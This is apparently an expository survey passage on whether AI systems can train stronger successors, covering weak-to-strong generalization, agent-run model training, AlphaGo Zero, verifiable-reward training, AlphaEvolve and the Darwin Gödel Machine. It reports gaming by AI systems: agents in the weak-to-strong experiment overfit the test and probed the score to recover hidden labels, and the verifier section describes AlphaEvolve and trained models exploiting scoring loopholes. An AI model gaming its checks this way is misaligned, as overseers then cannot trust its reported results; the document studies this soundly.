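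The teachers also stopped early. Of the 30 hours available, Sol used a little over one and Astra between four and seven, while the self-improvement runs in the table used 25 to 29. These hours exaggerate the difference in effort, because Astra issued 597 to 902 commands per run and Self only 161 to 454. The teachers' choice of method is more informative. Their final versions changed only the harness, not the model's weights, although the training service would have accepted examples written by a teacher. So they never used distillation, the method with the best record of improving a weaker model. The experiment shows that a stronger model does not automatically improve a weaker one when left to choose how, but it gives little evidence of how much the same model could improve it with a good method.

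The self-improvement run for knowledge is the closest thing here to recursive self-improvement. The system first rewrote its harness, which raised its score on the factual questions from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. The test had 500 questions, which makes this the most solid gain in the table. But the two gains do not show that the system had become better at improving itself, because Qu and colleagues did not have the original system run the second round for comparison, and it might have written equally good examples.

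### What limits the lifting

Better procedures help a great deal even when the agent stays the same. *TrainExplorer* gives an agent a library drawn from more than 300 research papers to plan from, and makes it change one part of the training at a time so it can tell what worked. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the agent, this raised the average on the original seven tests from 31.7% to 39.0%, above that of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such a procedure, agents tend to stick with their first plan. GLM-5.2 switched strategy in 9.5% of cases with ordinary tools and in 37.5% with *TrainExplorer*.

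Agents can also learn to be better trainers. Zheng and colleagues collected 350 complete records of agents training models, keeping only those in which the trained model closed more than half of the gap to the developer's version. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the records. Its score as a trainer of Qwen3-4B rose from 36.6% to 45.6%, and to 48.2% when they left out the poor decisions within each record, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5's 47.8%. The records included material related to the programming test, which makes the programming score suspect, but the largest gain was in health advice, from 23.6% to 50.2%. This is lifting applied to the ability to train other models, which is the ability that matters for the successor curve. It also gives some support to the "superteacher" in the parody of Good's argument, since a model can learn to teach better from examples of good teaching. Nobody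 has yet shown that the improved trainer can train a still better trainer.

More time alone did little for the early agents. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving its students after about five hours, and that agents offered 20 hours often quit before the tenth. Stronger agents with more machines can use a larger budget. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours, at a total cost of about $11,800. The agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model good at six kinds of task, without using any other model as a teacher.

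The agents raised the model's average score from 15.9% to 67.3%, compared with 66.5% for the developer's standard instruction-following version. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2% and the developer's scored 47.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The agents' model was much better at multi-step tasks in a simulated household and clearly worse at mathematics and logic. Still, the team of agents matched a professional release with one general model, which the agents in the ten-hour contest never had to attempt.

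Much of the public data the agents used consists of reasoning written by stronger models, so some of the improvement was ordinary distillation, though indirect. The agents themselves chose the data, combined known methods and fixed what went wrong. For example, one agent noticed that its model repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word. The agent changed the practice sessions to include answers produced that way. Together with a rebuilt set of problems, this change raised the score from 49.7% to 57.3%.

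Returns fell steeply. The agents reached about 60% after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. This was partly because they had too few different ideas. All four agents settled on the same collection of reasoning examples within the first hour and tested few alternatives afterwards. They were careful about the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether the answers were right. This is a small-scale example of the difficulty with Hall's plan to emulate the scientific community.

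The remaining shortfall is due to the agents' training methods rather than the student's size of 4 billion parameters. The developer's reasoning version of the same size scores 80.5% on the first set of tests and 63.0% on the hidden set, so a model this small can hold far more ability than the agents managed to give it. The agents had the knowledge to pass on, since they are far better at these tasks than any model of that size. But they lacked a training method as good as the developer's, which includes distillation from its own largest models, and the variety of ideas to find a better one. The student's capacity does eventually set a limit, as the capacity gap shows, but these agents did not reach it.

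## Experiments in which weaker AI systems train stronger ones

The agents that trained Qwen3-4B were far more capable than their student. Other researchers have had a weak model teach a stronger one. Most of these students finished well above their teachers, which could not happen if a teacher's ability capped its student's. But most of them also started above their teachers, so it is hard to say how much the teaching contributed.

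### Weak labels for a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps.

1. Train a small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples. Many of its labels are wrong.
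2. Train a much larger model on those labels. The larger model has already learned from a huge body of text, a stage known as *pretraining*.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student in step 2 outperforms its teacher. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures by how much:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

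where the ceiling is the score from step 3. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same student would score 80% with correct labels. The PGR is then 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels did no harm.

Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR in almost every case, but it varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the PGR was about 0.1 and rarely exceeded 0.2.

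The researchers also tried a chain of models in which each student taught a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles, where training had worked badly when the student was much larger than its teacher, but it made little difference on language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

### Why the student can beat its labels

The student ends up better than its teacher even though the training penalises it whenever they disagree. One reason is pretraining. A model that has read millions of film reviews can already tell praise from complaint, so the labels only need to indicate that this is the difference the task is about. Labels that are right 70% of the time are good enough for that.

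The other reason is that the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than its correct answers. The correct answers follow a pattern that the student can already represent, while many of the mistakes come from quirks of the teacher's smaller network. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to do so.

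With enough training, a student picks up its teacher's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues reduced this effect by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

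### What a weak teacher still limits

Later theory explains why the student improves and then stops. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student consisting of a single artificial neuron. For a sufficiently difficult task, a student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful, even from correct labels. A pretrained student starts near the right answer. Yao and colleagues prove that in large problems its expected squared distance from that answer after T training steps is at most about

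qᵀ · D₀ + (1 − qᵀ) · D∞, with D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

D₀ describes the starting point, and q is slightly below 1, so the first term fades with training and leaves D∞. The first part of D∞ reflects random noise and shrinks as the training step size, δ, gets smaller. The second part depends on φ, the teacher's systematic bias, and on μ, the strength of the pull towards the truth. Training cannot remove this second part, and doubling the teacher's bias quadruples it. The formula only limits how bad the student can be and does not prove that it can't do better, but the language models that Yao and colleagues tested did level off.

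The students in those tests were saved copies of two models from different stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teachers had about a billion parameters each. The earliest copies did not outperform their teachers, later ones did, and beyond some point more pretraining brought no further gain. The teachers were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the students' pretraining.

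Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much pretraining helps a small network learn a skill from a weak teacher. They represent the skill as one direction in a space of d dimensions, and assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to s of them. The student can then find the direction in roughly s^(3/2) steps, using only the weak teacher's output. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 steps, whereas a learner without pretraining would need at least about 10,000 examples. The weak teacher's error again limits the accuracy they can guarantee.

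Too many weak labels can also do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows this with an equally powerful teacher and student, each estimating p unknown coefficients in a linear equation. With p or more of the teacher's labels, the student can work out the teacher's coefficients exactly, so it reproduces every mistake. With fewer, it learns only part of what the teacher learned, mainly about the features that vary most in the data. If the teacher's useful knowledge is concentrated in those features and its errors are more spread out, the student loses more of the errors than of the knowledge and beats its teacher. With far too few labels, it may lose too much knowledge. The distillation experiments at Apple showed a similar decline in language models when the teacher labelled too many examples.

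This result shows that a student can surpass its teacher without being larger or better prepared. But the improvement is limited because the student only filters out some of the teacher's errors and learns nothing the teacher didn't know.

The best weak teacher depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example of two situations in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does worse when it can represent the teachers' largest error, because it then learns that error instead of ignoring it. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which situation applies. A designer may therefore need at least a few correct answers from another source to know whether training the student on the designer's own labels will help.

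### Nine agents look for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen 3-4B-Base, which is newer and eight times as large. The main task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had found weak-to-strong generalization particularly poor. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

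The teacher did not change, so the researchers' methods, rather than the teacher's ability, had held them to 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal activity or giving some examples more weight. When the agents began without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers.

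*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the full account of the study, describes several of the agents' methods. One that reached 0.93 searches the student's internal activity for a direction that behaves like a judgement of quality. If the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, it should give B a 20% chance when the two appear in the opposite order. The search uses this consistency and needs no labels, but it does not show which end of the direction means "better", so the teacher's labels are used to decide that. The student then trains mainly on examples where the teacher's label agrees with its own internal judgement, and further adjustments reward it for answers that are confident and do not depend on the order. The teacher's role resembles that of Ashby's employer, who makes a small choice and leaves most of the selecting to someone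 else.

The methods transferred only partly to other tasks. The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic sold to customers, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had reached only 0.78. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's own preferences was too crude.

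The figure of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The comparison with people is also uneven, since the two researchers only adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

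Opus 4.6 is far more capable than either Qwen model, so its success shows that a good method can get a great deal out of weak labels but gives no evidence that an agent can build something better than itself.

### Eliciting ability or creating it

The main objection to all these experiments is that the student's strength came from its pretraining, not from its weak teacher. The company behind Qwen had already used far more computing power on the large model than on the small one, and the small one could never have built it. On this view, the weak teacher doesn't create an ability but *elicits* it, meaning that it gets the model to use what it has already learned. In terms of the successor curve, the strong model's designer is the company that pretrained it. Burns and colleagues largely agree, writing that the weak supervisor's job is to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They also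 warned that their results may look too good because the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the tasks well. Superhuman skills might be harder to elicit because the text would lack such examples.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report figures in *Trust Functions* that support the objection. They trained a small network to estimate which of the teacher's labels were correct, based on the teacher's internal activity. The network learned from questions with known answers from a different test. They then trained the students only on the labels the network rated most reliable. In the table, the teacher is always Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly.

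| Student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1% with a teacher that was wrong almost half the time, about the same as with correct labels. This is strong evidence against the idea that a teacher's ability caps its student's. But in the middle row, 19.4 of the 27.4 points by which Qwen3-4B finished ahead of its teacher were there before any training. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.69. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting this initial lead by measuring improvement from the student's own starting score, but many reports of high PGR leave out how much of it the student had before training.

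Even the remaining gain may be elicitation. In the top row, the student is a copy of its own teacher, and it gained nine points. Its teacher knew nothing that it didn't know, so the training probably helped it to use its knowledge more reliably or to answer in the right form. (The network that picked the labels did have outside help, but even randomly chosen labels brought a gain of 6.6 points.)

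Results in competition mathematics were similar. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% before training. After training on unfiltered labels from teachers that scored about 4%, 11% and 19%, it scored 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8% respectively. The strongest teacher scored more than four times as high as the weakest but improved the student by about the same amount, which suggests that the skill did not come from the teachers.

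Some of the gain in other experiments does seem to come from the teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 sets of questions. Students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the teacher's, after allowing for how accurate both were. A weak teacher can know things that a strong student doesn't, and a student that learns them can outperform what either model could do alone. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so future students may gain less from their teachers.

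Elicitation still matters for the question of a ceiling. A designer trying to surpass itself may not recognise better work when it sees it, and it has no example to copy. These experiments make the first difficulty look less serious, because unreliable judgements can be enough to bring out good performance. They do little about the second, because in every case something other than the weaker system had already produced the ability.

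### Many weak teachers at once

The objection does not apply when the student has no earlier training. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The networks were not given the rules or shown a board, so everything they learned about chess came from the players' moves. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500. A player with a 500-point lead normally scores more than 90% against the weaker player.

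Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*, meaning that a model outperforms every expert whose data it learned from. It works like a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while 15% make each of four different blunders. A network that imitates the players exactly plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. But if 55% of players make the same mistake, the second network makes it every time.

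Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model that exactly reproduces the experts' average behaviour cannot outperform the best of them. The gain comes from lowering the model's temperature until it nearly always plays its most probable move. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where a single blunder could decide the game. The method can even work with one expert if the expert's mistakes are random, because the model then learns how the expert plays without them.

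A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The successor curve is therefore roughly f(1000) = 1500, f(1300) = 1500 and f(1500) = 1500, with a ceiling at 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the stronger players' moves being less varied, so that fewer of their errors cancelled. The networks were also small and were not given the board position, which may have limited them too. Whatever the cause, repeating the procedure would not have produced a network of grandmaster strength, and Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

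In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. They tested these using invented facts about fictional people and places, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. In the first test, each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly.

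The second way is to rely on experts on each subject. This works even when most people share a misconception, as long as experts write more about what they know, as lawyers do about law. The third is to combine knowledge. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model that learns from both may be able to name the capital of the person's birth country, which neither expert could. This comes closest to creating something new, since the answer appears nowhere in the data.

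All three depend on teachers that differ from one another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds (2026)* reports that when three copies of the same AI model discussed a question, they were no more accurate than the average of that model's separate answers. A group also cannot beat its best member if that member is consistently better and all members share the same biases. This somewhat supports the doubt about Hall's plan to emulate the scientific community with copies of one program.

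Pretraining is transcendence on a much larger scale, because language models learn from the writing of millions of people. This partly answers the objection that the student's strength came from elsewhere, since much of that strength came from people who were each weaker than the resulting model across the whole range of subjects it covers. The model may also combine what they know to reach conclusions that none of them reached. But to correct an error that nearly everyone makes, it needs better reasoning or evidence from outside the writing, such as the result of an experiment, because a vote would repeat the error.

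## How AI systems improve without a better teacher

If nearly all human Go players make the same mistake, a program can discover it by trying an unpopular move, finishing the game and seeing who wins. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely this way, with no human examples and no teacher better than itself.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described the training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program repeats four steps.

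1. A neural network looks at the board. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and produces an estimate, v, of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so at first both are worthless.
2. A search improves on the network's suggestions. Before each real move, it explores 1,600 imagined lines of play, always following the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the network's average estimate of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The search therefore begins with the moves the network favours and turns to others if those disappoint.
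3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The network trains on the finished games by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner, and the second is small when it predicts what the search would choose. The improved network then plays the next games.

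The teacher in this loop is the program itself, given extra computation to search through possible moves. After 40 days of training, a large version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played its most probable move. That gap corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Each round of training is therefore a case of lifting, in which the network moves towards a much stronger player. The program surpasses its earlier self because a better network also improves the search, which makes the teacher stronger than the network again.

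The finished games matter because the search relies on the network's own estimates. If the network overrated some kind of position, the search would keep choosing moves that lead to it, and the network would learn to favour it even more if losing those games didn't correct the estimate.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that each round improved the program only slightly, but the gains added up quickly. The first version played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee in a match by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences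 and later preferred variations that nobody had known.

### Checking is easier than solving

Many other tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers, the systems that check answers, into symbolic verifiers (such as proof checkers, compilers and test suites), learned verifiers (models trained to judge answers) and hybrids of the two.

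A good verifier can make an unreliable model reliable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 5% and k = 60, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A perfect verifier will pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, so adding it raises the success rate on the problem from 5% to about 95%.

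The model can then train on its successes. If this raises p to 10%, 29 attempts are enough for the same 95% chance of at least one success. Practice on one problem may also help with harder ones. The model might go from solving a harder problem once in 10,000 attempts to solving it once in 100, and it can practise on that problem next.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, automates this. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, the verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. With groups of 16 answers, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 56% of groups, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts does so in about one group in 600. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so it can't learn from a problem that it never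 solves.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a language model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found a sound solution to 24 of them.

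They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Distillation from a stronger model widened that range.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can reliably solve with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 4% of the time, for an average of 22%. With 128 attempts, it is almost certain to solve both. Training then raises A to 80% and lowers B to 0.1%, for an average of about 40%. The trained model has only a 12% chance of solving B in 128 attempts.

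Two studies from October 2026 support the sceptics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 trained models on physics and mathematics. Most of their gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, net of those only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes, only about five held up on closer checking.

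Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. The base model scored 18.4% when it wrote the answers itself but used the trained model's next word wherever their first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Simply making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. The base model evidently had most of the necessary skill. Still, the few substituted words may matter a great deal, just as a strong chess player may agree with a weaker one on most moves and win because of the others.

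The best evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every test problem. Rewarding only perfect programs taught it nothing. With partial credit for each test a program passed, it began to improve but soon stalled. When Sun and colleagues started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only perfect programs, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, then suddenly improved and eventually solved the whole family.

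A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model would solve the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and would fail 128 times in a row almost three times out of four. If training raised its success rate on each step to 70%, it would solve the whole problem 17% of the time. In the paper's experiments, models practised only single steps in unfamiliar kinds of algebra, and their success rates on longer problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps.

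The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A model that becomes more reliable at short tasks can complete long ones that it almost never completed before, which is a new ability for most practical purposes.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconciled the findings by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. The models first learned from arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved only their success on the first attempt. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, it raised their success with 128 attempts by as much as 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had hardly ever solved. Training on problems that were much too hard brought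 no such gain.

Training can extend what a model can already sometimes do, but larger advances remain difficult. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, models trained by reinforcement learning still scored near zero in most cases that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had seen a few two-part problems could learn to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew only the separate skills did not learn to combine them.

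Self-play avoids much of this difficulty. AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent as good as itself, so every game had a winner to learn from, even when both sides played at random. By contrast, someone training a language model has to find problems of the right difficulty and replace them as the model improves. AlphaGo Zero also shows that reinforcement learning can create ability rather than just bring it out, because its network started with random settings and had no hidden knowledge of Go.

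### Systems that write their own problems

One way to keep the difficulty right is to have the model write its own problems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes two such systems. Absolute Zero writes reasoning tasks and checks them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger, which writes problems, and a Solver, which tries to answer them.

Running code can confirm that an answer is right, but not that the problem was worth solving. Go has a single goal, so anything that helps a player win is progress. A system that writes its own reasoning problems, however, could become excellent at a narrow kind of puzzle and improve at little else. In RSI-Env, self-written training examples produced modest and uneven gains.

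### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves programs rather than the model that writes them. A person supplies a simple starting program and a function that scores any program automatically. Language models suggest changes, and the system runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones in a database. It then gives the models some of these programs and their scores when they suggest the next changes.

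The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications; since 1969, the best comparable method had needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, a small instance of recursive self-improvement. But the model does not learn from the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so the next problem starts with the same model.

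Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It did best on problems that could be solved by combining standard ideas, but where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination. It also did much better when an expert in the subject wrote its instructions. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight, though other AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics.

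One of their experiments helps explain why surpassing the best known result is harder than catching up to it. The task was to find a small set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it the hint that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually found several such sets. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, these leave out about ten times as many points. A hint that a better answer exists can therefore be a large advantage, and a designer trying to beat the best known result doesn't have one.

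### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system can also apply the same method to its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple harness. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its harness. The edited agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a much better one.

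The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best one.

Unlike RSI-Env, the experiment also included a second version for comparison, in which the original agent made all the changes. The gains in that version soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at coding and also at improving agents, which is the ability the successor curve measures. However, a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck would take a long time.

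The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes the language model inside its agents, which limits how much they can improve. Its best agent was about as good as the best openly available human-designed agent, but worse than the best private ones. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model into the final harness, the score rose to 59.5%, while the same model scored 19.0% in the original harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change how it picks which agent to modify next. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications.

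### When the check fails

All these methods depend on the verifier, and a system that searches hard enough will find the verifier's flaws. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, if a verifier checks only a few hundred points to test whether a curve stays above zero, it may accept a curve that dips below zero between them.

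Small flaws matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The verifier is almost perfect on the easiest problems here, but on the hardest, more than 90% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A model trained on those answers will mainly learn how to get past the verifier. A system that keeps moving to harder problems therefore needs an increasingly accurate verifier.

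A verifier that checks only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning may give a reader too little reliable information to check its answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced reward exploitation by also checking each step, which they could do because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step.

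Models often evaluate their own work poorly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports that when a model tries to correct itself without outside evidence, its answers can get worse. A misunderstanding that leads to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. Models do better when they have external evidence, such as search results or the error messages from a program they have just run.

A model that trains on its own output with no check gradually gets worse, which researchers call *model collapse*. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, and the next model learns from only 1,000 of those sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the fact. Once the fact is gone, later models can't recover it from their predecessors' writing. Common errors are much more likely to survive, and each generation can add new ones. After many rounds,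 the models write less varied text and retain less information about anything unusual.

AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games, 29 million in the longer run, and did not decline because the rules of Go added correct information to every game. Training with a verifier can still make a model's answers less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that 16 answers from their base model had 15.6 different openings on average, while 16 from the trained model had 3.2. Keeping some human writing or other fresh data in the training data helps preserve variety.

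### Tasks without a good verifier

No program can score a legal argument, a novel or a plan for reforming a school system as reliably as it can score a game of Go. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that methods that work well in mathematics and coding are hard to extend to open-ended tasks like these. Developers can ask people to judge the answers or train a *reward model* to imitate their judgements, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that systems tend to exploit reward models too. A ceiling near human level is most plausible for these tasks, because once the judges can no longer tell which answer is better, further training rewards answers that impress them, whether or not they are better.

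Even so, this ceiling would lie at the level of human judgement, which is often well above human performance. Many readers can recognise a better novel than they could write. If a model wrote a thousand drafts and good critics chose the best, that draft might be better than anything the critics or the model could have written in one try. Repeated training on such choices could make the model much better than most human writers before the critics became unable to tell which drafts were better.

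In other tasks, real-world results show whether an answer is right, but slowly. A drug trial can show whether a treatment works even if no doctor could have predicted it. Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that need manual experiments because AlphaEvolve has to score thousands of candidates automatically. Without a quick verifier, progress on such tasks is slow and expensive, but human judgement does not limit the level an AI system can eventually reach.

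Some parts of AI design are easy to check. A computer can quickly test whether new code runs faster, and standard tests can compare two finished models. It is much harder to check whether a model will be good at designing its successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding scores as a substitute, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper found a mismatch between such scores and an agent's ability to produce better successors, so the scores can mislead. The surest check is to let the model build a successor and test the result, which for a leading model can take months and a great deal of computing power.

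## What people learn from AI systems that outperform them

AI training that relies on human judges could produce more capable systems if AI also made the judges more capable. People often do better work with an AI system at hand, but only improvement that lasts when the system is taken away counts as raising their capability. For example, a driver with satellite navigation can find an address in an unfamiliar city but may still be lost when the phone's battery runs out.

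Go and chess provide the longest records of what people learn from AI systems and can still use without them. Programs play both games far better than any person, tournament rules forbid players from consulting them during games, and archives hold moves going back decades.

### Professional Go players

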